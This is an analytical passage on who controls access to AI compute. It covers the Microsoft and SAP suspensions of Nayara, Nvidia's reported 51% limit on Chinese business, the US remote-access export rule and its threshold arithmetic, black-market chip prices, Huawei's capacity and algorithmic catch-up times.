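The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, which cut off the company's email and access to data stored in Microsoft's cloud. Nayara had paid for its licenses and got no advance warning, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

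Nayara sued and, in a statement quoted by S&P Global, blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation of recent EU sanctions". By the time the Delhi High Court took up the case on July 30, twelve days after the sanctions began, Microsoft had already restored all of Nayara's services. Nayara withdrew its petition but kept the right to return to court (Thyagarajan, 2025, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The court therefore never ruled on whether Microsoft had acted legally.

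It is hard to tell how much damage the suspension did, because a company has reason to stress the harm to a judge and play it down to its customers. Nayara complained in court of severe disruption, but once the services were back it announced that there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025).

The German software company SAP also suspended its services to Nayara that July, and this dispute lasted much longer. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to restore the services, finding that the suspension appeared to breach the contract (Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026)). SAP argued that its German parent could face criminal liability under EU sanctions. The judge replied that the Indian subsidiary was a separate company and that the contract gave Indian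 law priority over foreign rules.

The two suppliers acted differently under the same sanctions, which suggests that at least Microsoft had some choice. SAP probably had less, because EU law applies directly to its parent company. Government action therefore explains SAP's conduct better than Microsoft's. It looks more like Microsoft did more than the sanctions required, then reversed its decision when the customer went to court.

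The SAP order also shows that a refused customer can sometimes turn to a court, so the argument for company power goes too far when it claims there is nobody to appeal to. But the order is only an interim ruling, and it came almost fourteen months after the suspension. Business Standard reports that the judge gave weight to Nayara's role in meeting about 8% of India's energy needs, which no AI startup could match. Nayara's contract also helped its case unusually well. A customer that had agreed to let its supplier end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice would find it much harder to show a breach.

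### Cut-offs of AI chips

Microsoft did not cut off access to the chips an AI developer needs to train a model in either case. The Israeli unit lost some AI services, and Nayara lost office software. It is hard to find a well-documented case from 2026 in which a cloud company cut off an AI developer's access to chips for breaking the company's acceptable-use policy.

The lack of known cases could mean that such cut-offs are rare. A cloud company has little reason to lose a paying customer, and the largest customers may have contracts like OpenAI's. But a startup suspended for misconduct has even more reason to keep quiet than one that couldn't get chips, and its supplier may owe it confidentiality. So the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that suppliers don't use this power.

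The 2026 refusals that became public concern groups of customers rather than one customer's conduct. For example, some Nvidia sellers refused to supply neoclouds that rent to Chinese firms.

### Rules about who the customer is

An acceptable-use policy restricts what customers do, but a company can also exclude customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its head office in Beijing. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* make compliance with its policy on supported regions a condition of using its models.

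Ownership can be ambiguous too, though it sounds easier to check than conduct. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore startup. Multiplying the stakes gives 48%, just under the limit. But because the Chinese company controls the holding company, a supplier could reasonably count the holding company's full 60% stake.

Anthropic's rule restricts the use of its models, not chips. A company that loses access to Claude can still rent 1,000 chips from a cloud company that accepts it and train its own model. Without access to chips, a company can't train a large model, though it may be able to build a product on somebody else's.

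The two kinds of access do affect each other. Programmers use AI models to write the software for new ones, and developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Losing access to Claude could slow a developer down, but it can switch to another company's model in an afternoon, while finding another large cluster may take months.

Suppliers differ in which customers they refuse. In 2026 Microsoft was expanding its cloud and AI services for Chinese companies such as ByteDance even as it shrank its own operations in China, according to Domain-b's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom keeps a window open* (2026). A customer excluded by one company's ownership rule can therefore still buy AI services from another supplier whose rules allow it.

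### Rules about where a chip can run

A chip designer can restrict a product even after a customer has bought it. Nvidia's GeForce cards, which it sells mainly for video games, can also run AI software and cost far less than its data center chips. At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the license for the GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, to prohibit use in data centers. It made an exception for blockchain processing, which cryptocurrencies rely on.

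The buyer owns the card and can resell it. But the card is of little use without the driver, which Nvidia licenses rather than sells, so Nvidia can use the license to control where the card operates. A university that filled a server room with gaming cards to save money could break the license without misusing the cards.

The clause mainly protects Nvidia's prices. Anyone can avoid it by buying the expensive chips, so it raises costs for developers with the least money but doesn't keep out well-funded ones. It matters less for the largest models, because gaming cards lack the high-bandwidth memory and fast connections that big training runs need.

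It is unclear how much force the restriction still has in late 2026. License terms can change between driver versions, so an operator has to check the license for the version it installs. No well-known court ruling has settled what counts as a data center or whether Nvidia could enforce the clause against a small laboratory.

### Harmful use and fair warning

There is a good case for letting suppliers refuse. A cloud company that knows a customer is using its machines to spy on civilians is helping to do it. The company can stop its own part at once, while a lawsuit or new law might take years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, usually worries about powerful technology companies, but it called Microsoft's decision "a positive step against surveillance" and pressed Google and Amazon to explain how they were keeping their own human rights promises.

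Customers also have a good case for being told why they were refused or cut off. Suppliers make mistakes, and a customer can't correct one without knowing the accusation. A supplier that competes with its customers may also have a self-interested motive. If Microsoft suspended a startup that was building a rival to Copilot and cited a vague security risk, outsiders couldn't tell whether the risk was real. Giving specific reasons would protect honest suppliers as well as customers.

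Giving notice in every case is harder to defend, because it gives a harmful customer time to leave. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings weeks before Microsoft acted. If a customer is attacking other people's computers, even an hour's warning may be too long. But Nayara's case was less urgent, and a few days' warning would have let the company copy its data and argue about the sanctions before it lost its email.

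The Hindustan Times opinion article *Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* (2026) considers a country's dependence on a foreign supplier a problem when the supplier can interrupt an essential service and the country can't restore it before serious harm follows. By that standard, an AI developer with a saved copy of its model and another cloud company ready to take it can tolerate an abrupt cut-off, but a hospital running its diagnoses on rented chips or a startup with two months of cash left can't.

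CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI suggests that suppliers can afford to provide notice, reasons and help with appeals, at least for a customer worth billions of dollars. Reviewing every suspended hobbyist's account with the same care would be expensive, but Google already promises most customers a reply to an appeal within two business days. However, Google decides these appeals against its own decisions, so the reviewer isn't independent.

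## Limits on Chinese customers: company rules and US rules compared

In late 2026, chip suppliers turned away Chinese companies more openly than any other customers. Nvidia's limit on them became public in early November, an American rule followed about two weeks later, and some sellers of Nvidia chips then set stricter limits than either. Whether companies or governments decide who gets compute depends on whether the companies acted for their own reasons or followed the government. The dates alone don't show which, because a company can comply with a rule before the government issues it.

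### Sales first, rentals later

On chip sales, the US government acted before companies did. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released rules requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, the license requirement has also covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

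The Bureau advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. ServerNews reports in *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) that Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 advanced accelerators from Oracle, and that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, secured 36,000 through a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud.

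| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US government | Advanced AI chips need a license for China |
| November 2023 | US government | The requirement follows Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| Late 2025 | Chinese government | State-funded data centers may not use foreign AI chips |
| January 2026 | US government | Some chips become easier to license for China; the House passes a bill on remote access |
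| July 2026 | Nvidia | Cuts its list of authorized customers in Asia |
| November 3 | Nvidia | Reported to want at least 51% of cloud partners' services sold to non-Chinese firms |
| November 16 to 19 | US government | Announces a remote-access rule, which takes effect three days later |
| November 26 | Sellers of Nvidia chips | Reported to refuse neoclouds that rent to any Chinese firm |
| Late November | Nvidia | Reported to have halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries |
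| February 17, 2027 | US government | Deadline for data centers already serving Chinese firms above the threshold |

Nvidia reportedly made its July cut under pressure from Washington. According to ServerNews, the company drew up a list of organizations that had passed its checks against resale to China, which cut the number of its Asian customers by more than half. Less smuggled hardware then reached China, and Chinese companies turned to renting compute abroad. Nvidia's July policy therefore probably sent business to the overseas clouds that its November policy restricted.

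The two policies are different kinds of evidence. Passing restricted chips on to China was already illegal, so Nvidia's July policy mostly determined how thoroughly it would enforce an existing law. Its November policy limited rentals that the Bureau had treated as outside its controls for almost 18 years.

### What Nvidia asked of its cloud partners

The Financial Times made the 51% instruction public, citing five people familiar with it. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* that Nvidia's sales force and regional teams passed it on by word of mouth, that it applied only to new contracts, and that Nvidia had never imposed such a limit before. It covered Nvidia's customers worldwide.

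Nobody outside those conversations knows exactly what the 51% is a share of. Four accounts describe it in four ways:

- Stan's first article describes it as a share of the services a cloud company sells.
- Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* treats it as a share of the operator's overall business.
- Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a share of revenue.
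- Stan's later article has Nvidia refusing to sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

Whether a limit measures revenue or GPUs can change the result. For example, a hypothetical cloud company rents 60% of its GPUs to Chinese firms. It earns half its revenue from GPUs and the other half from hosting websites and storage for local businesses. Chinese firms then account for only 30% of its revenue, so the company easily passes a revenue test but fails a GPU test.

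It is also unclear whether the limit applies to a cloud company's whole business or only to the new chips. If it covers the whole business, a company with 90% Chinese customers would have to bring that share below 49% before Nvidia would sign another contract with it. If it covers only the new chips, the company could keep its existing tenants and fill its next building with other customers. The reports also don't explain how Nvidia classifies a Singapore startup with a Chinese parent. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), it is uncertain whether the measure is mandatory.

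Some of this confusion probably arose because salespeople in a dozen countries were explaining an unwritten policy. But a spoken instruction had advantages for Nvidia, which still hoped to sell permitted chips in China. Without a document, the Chinese government had nothing official to answer. When reporters asked about the Financial Times article, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of it and that China hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country.

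In a statement to the news agency AFP, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying instead that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." In a longer version published by ServerNews, Nvidia argues that American policy encourages cloud companies everywhere to build on American infrastructure. This is an argument for selling chips as widely as possible, which is strange coming from a company that had just told its customers to turn business away.

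Cloud operators complained, at least in private. One Singapore company told the Financial Times that the limit would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly, because customers with no connection to China were hard to find. The company had an obvious interest in a looser limit, but if its experience is typical, the instruction came close to requiring operators to find a new business, since American AI developers mostly rent closer to home.

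### Who needs a license under the American rule

The government's version is far more precise. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the restricted customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed group includes China and Hong Kong. A license may be necessary at three points:

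1. **Before the chips move.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that gives such companies a "significant volume" of computing power.
2. **When the use changes.** If an overseas data center starts providing that much computing power after it has its chips, its owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips, needs a license.
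3. **When the service already exists.** Data centers that were above the limit before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, which is until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick the products or videos to show people. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose TikTok videos, but the provider would need a license before ByteDance trained a large model on those chips. The same chips can do both jobs, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy may struggle to tell which one they are doing.

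A separate part of the rule covers where chips go, regardless of who rents them. Advanced chips now need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the sale. So a Singaporean neocloud building a data center in Malaysia has to wait for a license for its chips, while Microsoft could build the same data center without one, as long as it didn't plan to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The requirement is aimed at China, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

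### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau has used this measure since 2023. A chip's score is the peak number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on.

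For Nvidia's H100:

1. The chip does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers.
2. Multiplying by 8 gives 15,832 points.
3. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96.

A data center can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a license. The H100 does about half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8 bits, but the numbers are twice as long, so the score is nearly the same. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for calculations that skip certain zeros, but the Bureau's definition excludes that figure. Including it would halve the number of chips allowed.

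The division works only because the rule adds chips together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for one data center or for several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 700 chips in each of two connected buildings.

It is less clear whether the count is per customer, because the Bureau refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Suppose five unrelated Chinese startups each rent 200 H100s in the same data center. Together they have 1,000 chips and about 15.8 million points, which is over the threshold, but each has only about 3.2 million. Morrison Foerster lists how the rule adds up computing power as a key subject for companies to raise in public comments, which the Bureau is accepting until January 19, 2027.

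Fewer of the newer chips fit under the threshold. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 36,000 points, so the limit is 333 of them. A leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than the threshold allows. ByteDance's 36,000 chips would total more than 47 times the threshold even if none were faster than an H100.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A Chinese developer that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours, would need its supplier to get a license. It could instead rent 757 for forty days, which would provide slightly more chip-hours and stay below the threshold. This works for modest projects, but a large model would take years longer.

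A company can probably stay under the limit more easily when running a finished model than when training one. Training ties thousands of chips together, which is what the Bureau means by linked data centers. To answer users' questions, a company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, although each operator would still have to verify the company's identity.

### Which limit is stricter

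Nvidia's limit is a percentage and the government's is a fixed amount, so which is stricter depends on the size of the cloud company. The table assumes that all of the company's chips are H100s in one data center, that Nvidia measures the 51% in chips, and that the government's threshold covers all Chinese customers together.

| H100s in the data center | Chinese share allowed by Nvidia | Allowed by the US without a license | Allowed by the sellers' reported condition |
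|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 245 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,545 | 757 | 757 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 757 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 757 | 0 |

Nvidia's limit is stricter than the government's for cloud companies with fewer than about 1,545 chips, but above that size the government's is stricter, and the difference grows quickly. A company with 100,000 chips could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese firms and stayed within Nvidia's limit, while the Bureau would require a license for anything over 0.8%.

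The clouds that matter for training large models have well over 1,545 chips, and for them Nvidia's instruction was the weaker rule. It also didn't affect existing contracts, while the Bureau gave existing services 90 days. For large operators, the Bureau's rule therefore largely replaced Nvidia's within about two weeks of the first reports. Nvidia's instruction still applies to small operators and to large ones that get a license. If the Bureau licensed a neocloud to serve Tencent, Nvidia could still stop Tencent from taking more than 49%.

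### Why sellers refused everyone

The day after the Bureau's announcement, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia was warning customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. On November 26 CNBC reported, citing two people, that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. The Hindustan Times headline, *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026), calls the message a warning, which is milder than CNBC's version. If CNBC is right, a neocloud with 10,000 chips that wants to rent ten of them to a Chinese university can't buy from these sellers, although the Bureau's rule doesn't prohibit such a small rental.

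The rule gives sellers good reasons to go this far. A server maker needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its customer will exceed the threshold, and in American export law knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. The server maker can't see a neocloud's rental contracts for next year. If the neocloud has no Chinese tenants, there is nothing to count toward the threshold and much less to explain to an investigator. Similar over-compliance followed earlier American blacklists, and sellers lose little by it when other buyers are waiting.

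Sellers also have to worry about deals they have already made. Morrison Foerster writes that the Bureau's rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. If the Bureau believes that some of those deals were illegal at the time, a company that relied on the Bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions may be less safe than it thought. A seller's customer could also be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, as happened to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company involved in the scandal around Huang, and six of its affiliates (Shilov 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

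Nobody has reported whether the sellers acted independently. Nvidia may have told them to refuse, or each may have chosen caution on its own because they all faced the same threat. Either way, when one seller turns a neocloud away, the next one does too.

Nvidia's reported halt on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is easier to explain, because they are four of the five countries where shipments now require a license. Nvidia may simply be following that rule if it pauses shipments to a Singaporean buyer. It would be going beyond the law if it also held back servers for American companies' data centers, which are exempt, but the reports don't make clear whose servers were held back.

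### Who can object

The Bureau's rule is published under a docket number, the public can comment on it, and a company that wants an exception can apply for a license. These are advantages over a restriction that a supplier's sales manager conveys by phone, but they are limited. The Bureau put the rule into effect before asking for comments. It also judges applications under its own rule, and a neocloud that needs rental income to repay its lenders may fail before it gets a decision. Chinese companies have even less recourse, because the exporter or the data center, not the Chinese company, must get the license.

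The government wasn't entirely open about its own decision either. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) An agency doesn't usually announce that somebody else wrote its rule, and the wording suggests that officials disagreed about whether or how to act.

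A neocloud that objects to Nvidia's 51% instruction has no known procedure for challenging it. It can argue with its sales contact, buy from AMD, or try to get Nvidia's chips from a reseller. It would also have trouble suing over an instruction with no written record. The reports on the sellers' condition don't even name the companies involved.

China's government, the only party with the power to retaliate, responded more strongly once the limit became official. In early November its spokeswoman had only expressed a hope for fair treatment. After the Bureau's rule took effect, China threatened countermeasures, according to Stan. Beijing evidently thought it could bargain with another government over an American regulation, whereas a rumor about a company's sales policy gave it little to respond to.

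### The chips China could buy, and the ones it wouldn't

The US government never banned all chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy for certain chips. Its conditions included capping sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and checking who would use the chips remotely. But Nvidia could reportedly fill only about 1%, or $700 million, of a $70 billion Chinese order for permitted chips. By November, Chinese companies were running short of both rented capacity and the Nvidia cards they could legally buy, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

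This appears to be the clearest case of shortage in the dispute. The sale was legal, the buyers wanted the chips, and Nvidia had argued for years that it should be allowed to sell them. The $70 billion is about 60% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, and no company would give up that much without a good reason.

Chinese buyers may have padded the order, however, so real demand may have been well under $70 billion. Nvidia also chooses what to make from its wafers and memory, as it reportedly did when it paused H200 production in March. The certificate that exports won't delay American orders gives the government some influence over that choice. A Chinese buyer that is served last can't tell whether the reason is the shortage, Nvidia's product plans or the certificate.

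The Chinese government also limits which chips Chinese customers can use, independently of the US government and American companies. Stan notes that in late 2025 it barred foreign AI chips from data centers that receive state money, to support domestic suppliers. Those data centers can't use Nvidia's chips even if the US government and Nvidia both agree to the sale. Private Chinese companies still paid smugglers several times the list price for American chips, so the ban doesn't explain their difficulty getting them.

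### How the three accounts did

If companies decide who gets compute, we would expect some to restrict Chinese customers before the law did, and different companies to set different limits. Both happened. Nvidia gave its instruction before the rule, no US regulation contained a 51% requirement, and the sellers set their limit at zero.

That view doesn't explain well why Nvidia would want such a limit. Huang had spent much of the year arguing for more sales to China. Nvidia was also guaranteeing neoclouds' rental income, so telling them to turn tenants away made Nvidia more likely to have to pay. It had little commercial reason to impose the limit by choice. The scandal around Huang doesn't explain the limit either, since the instruction became public on November 3, five days before Nvidia began investigating him.

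The reports suggest that ordinary commerce only partly explains who gets chips. Under ordinary commerce, a Chinese order would wait its turn like any other, perhaps for a long time, and the unfilled $70 billion order fits that fairly well. But any finished data center that could pay would also get its chips, whoever its tenants were. Sellers reportedly refused neoclouds because of their tenants' nationality, in the same weeks that thousands of B300s were for sale.

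The view that governments decide best fits the timing of events. Nvidia cut its Asian customer list, reportedly after pressure from Washington. It warned its customers a day after the Bureau announced the rule, and the sellers' refusals became public within ten days. Nvidia also halted shipments to countries the Bureau had just named. The 51% instruction is the exception, as nobody has reported that an official asked for it.

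But the rule surprised very few people. The House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access in January, and on November 12 The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing a rule that could help it answer its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal, which may explain why it came out that week, but the idea was much older. Nvidia could expect the rule when it gave its instruction, much as SWIFT could expect American sanctions when it cut off Iranian banks. Nvidia may have hoped that a voluntary limit of 49% would persuade Washington not to impose a lower one, though this is a guess.

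Most likely, the American government decided that Chinese companies would get less compute, and the companies that supply it decided how much less and who else would be hurt. The suppliers' decision determines whether a Chinese university can rent ten chips, and whether a Singaporean neocloud with one Chinese tenant can buy any.

A better test will come after February 17 if the Bureau grants a neocloud a license to serve a Chinese company. Nvidia's sellers would then supply the neocloud if they had been following US government policy all along, so a continued refusal would be their own decision.

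## What a lack of access does to AI capability

If Tencent lost access to the Nvidia chips it rents abroad but could quickly rent similar ones elsewhere, it would face some extra expense and inconvenience. Otherwise, it would have to build AI with fewer or slower chips, and the effect on its AI capability would depend on how far better algorithms could make up for the missing hardware. Suppliers have much less control over who builds capable AI if their customers can usually find a substitute.

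### Chips from other American designers

An American startup that Nvidia turns away can buy from AMD or rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. These would work, but few are available. According to Goldman, Amazon's chief executive told shareholders in April 2026 that some Trainium chips were largely sold out years in advance. Google gives its own AI laboratory priority, and AMD needs the same kinds of memory and packaging that Nvidia has reserved. The startup's engineers would also have to spend time moving their code off CUDA, time they couldn't spend improving the model.

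Companies that order new chips from Nvidia can wait months for them. In November 2026, B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive and GB300s took 14 to 26 weeks, according to Taiwanese supply chain sources cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). With generations a year apart, a startup that ordered chips on release day and waited 40 weeks would get them only about three months before the next generation came out.

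Chinese companies gain little by switching between American chip designers, because the American rules restrict chips by speed. An AMD chip as fast as an Nvidia chip faces the same restriction. Designing their own chips doesn't avoid the restrictions either, because foundries such as TSMC and Samsung need a license to make chips designed in China, according to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. A customer refused only by Nvidia can switch to another American designer after a delay and rewriting a lot of software, but a refusal by the American government rules out all the American substitutes.

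### What Huawei can supply

Huawei is the obvious alternative for a Chinese developer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. They rate Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

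SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy the lithography machines that print the densest circuits. Huawei therefore plans to build bigger chips and connect up to 8,192 of them into one system. Distant chips in such a system exchange data more slowly than neighboring ones, which hinders training because the chips have to keep sharing results. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

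In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They used the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that the site's capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, or roughly 3% to 12% across the confidence interval.

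Comparing single buildings is a poor guide to how much compute Chinese companies have in total, because they have relied heavily on chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. The same estimate projected growth to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it predates the American rule on remote access.

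Huawei would struggle to replace 1 million H100s. Cottier and Bye rate its Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so it would need about 1.3 million of them. It had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, and those already had owners. Replacing the H100s with Ascend 950s, which Somala and Bye rate at half an H100 each, would take 2 million chips, more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. Huawei can supply a few large Chinese laboratories if they get priority, but then the company or the Chinese government has to decide which ones.

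### Where the freed chips went

After the American rule took effect in November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s they had meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, according to three people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One of them, the president of an AI hardware marketplace, said a seller had told him it was selling because of the rule.

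These chips would help a startup facing a 40-week wait, but there aren't many of them. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so 5,000 B300s would equal 12,500 H100s, a little over 1% of what Chinese companies were renting. The startup would also need a building with enough power and cooling.

Data centers in Asia are trying to find American and Western European tenants for capacity they had planned to rent to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the price of renting a B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, wouldn't name the buyers or sellers, so it isn't clear how much of the capacity has found new tenants.

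The chips taken from Chinese customers have so far lowered prices slightly for other renters. A small developer that wants 1,000 chips for thirty days would now pay about $5.18 million instead of $5.56 million. A year earlier, at $4.55 per chip-hour, it would have paid $3.28 million.

The rule may not be the only cause of the discount. Jain says prices began falling in October, before either Nvidia's or the government's limit on Chinese customers became public. But more capacity could become available as the February 17 license deadline approaches. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the rule. Jain expects prices to keep falling.

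### The price of a smuggled server

Chinese buyers can also get restricted chips from smugglers. The black-market price of a B300 system in China had reached $2.8 million by November 9, according to Downing. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by November 26 servers were openly on sale for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, which implies an American price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. Downing calls the system a rack but probably means the same kind of eight-chip server.

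The table uses an American price of $600,000 and spreads the cost of each chip over six years of constant use. It leaves out the cost of electricity and repairs.

| | American price | Black market, November 9 | Black market, top price on November 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $600,000 | $2.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Each chip | $75,000 | $350,000 | $425,000 |
| Chips for $100 million | 1,333 | 286 | 235 |
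| Cost per chip-hour | $1.43 | $6.66 | $8.09 |

At $2.8 million, a Chinese laboratory gets about a fifth as many chips as an American one for the same money. A buyer with $100 million gets over 1,000 fewer chips because of the barrier.

The table also suggests why renting abroad was so popular. At the early November price, a smuggled chip cost nearly as much per hour as an ordinary rental, and the buyer had to pay for all six years upfront. Anyone who could count on renting had little reason to buy one. Over the rest of the month, the black-market price rose while rents outside China fell. A worldwide shortage would have raised both, so the barrier is the more likely cause. The black-market increase may be smaller than it appears, however, because $3.4 million is the top of a range and the earlier figure may not be.

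A high price doesn't indicate how many chips reach China, because the buyers may be a few desperate companies or a large part of the industry. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Even thousands of chips would be far fewer than the million that Chinese companies could rent.

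Buyers of smuggled chips also can't expect normal support from Nvidia. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by reporters who met middlemen and users around Asia, describes independent repair shops that salvage valuable parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. This repair trade shows that the black market is well established, but a laboratory that depends on smuggled chips will have trouble keeping 20,000 of them running together for months.

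### Smaller models

Developers can also try to reduce the compute they need. Bryan Catanzaro, the Nvidia researcher who couldn't get enough of his own company's chips, told Goldman that "in a supply-constrained world, efficiency is also intelligence." For example, a startup that wants to sort insurance claims can adapt one of his team's Nemotron models in days instead of training a large model itself.

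This works well for companies that want to use AI, but less well for those trying to build the best models, because they have to go beyond what anyone can download. Efficiency doesn't necessarily free up chips, either. Catanzaro pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a laboratory short of chips benefit from another developer's computing. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), Chinese companies used distillation alongside smuggled and rented chips, but American laboratories and the US government moved to restrict all three in November 2026. A laboratory that loses all three at once can't use one to make up for another.

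### How long better algorithms take to close a gap

A laboratory that still has too few chips after trying all of these has to rely on better algorithms. Researchers account for both chips and algorithms by measuring effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A new method that trains an equally good model with half the operations doubles efficiency, and therefore doubles the effective compute of every chip that uses it.

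Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Consider a laboratory with a quarter of a rival's chips and equally good algorithms:

1. To match the rival's present effective compute, it needs algorithms four times as efficient.
2. After *t* years, efficiency has grown by a factor of 6 to the power *t*, so *t* must satisfy 6^*t* = 4.
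3. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 4 ÷ ln 6 = 1.386 ÷ 1.792, or about 0.77 years.

The laboratory therefore needs a little over nine months to reach its rival's current level. The same calculation applies to gaps of other sizes, and the last column shows how much the results depend on the sixfold estimate.

| Rival's advantage in chips | Time to match its present level at 6× a year | At 3× a year |
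|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 15 months |
| 14 times (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 18 months | 29 months |
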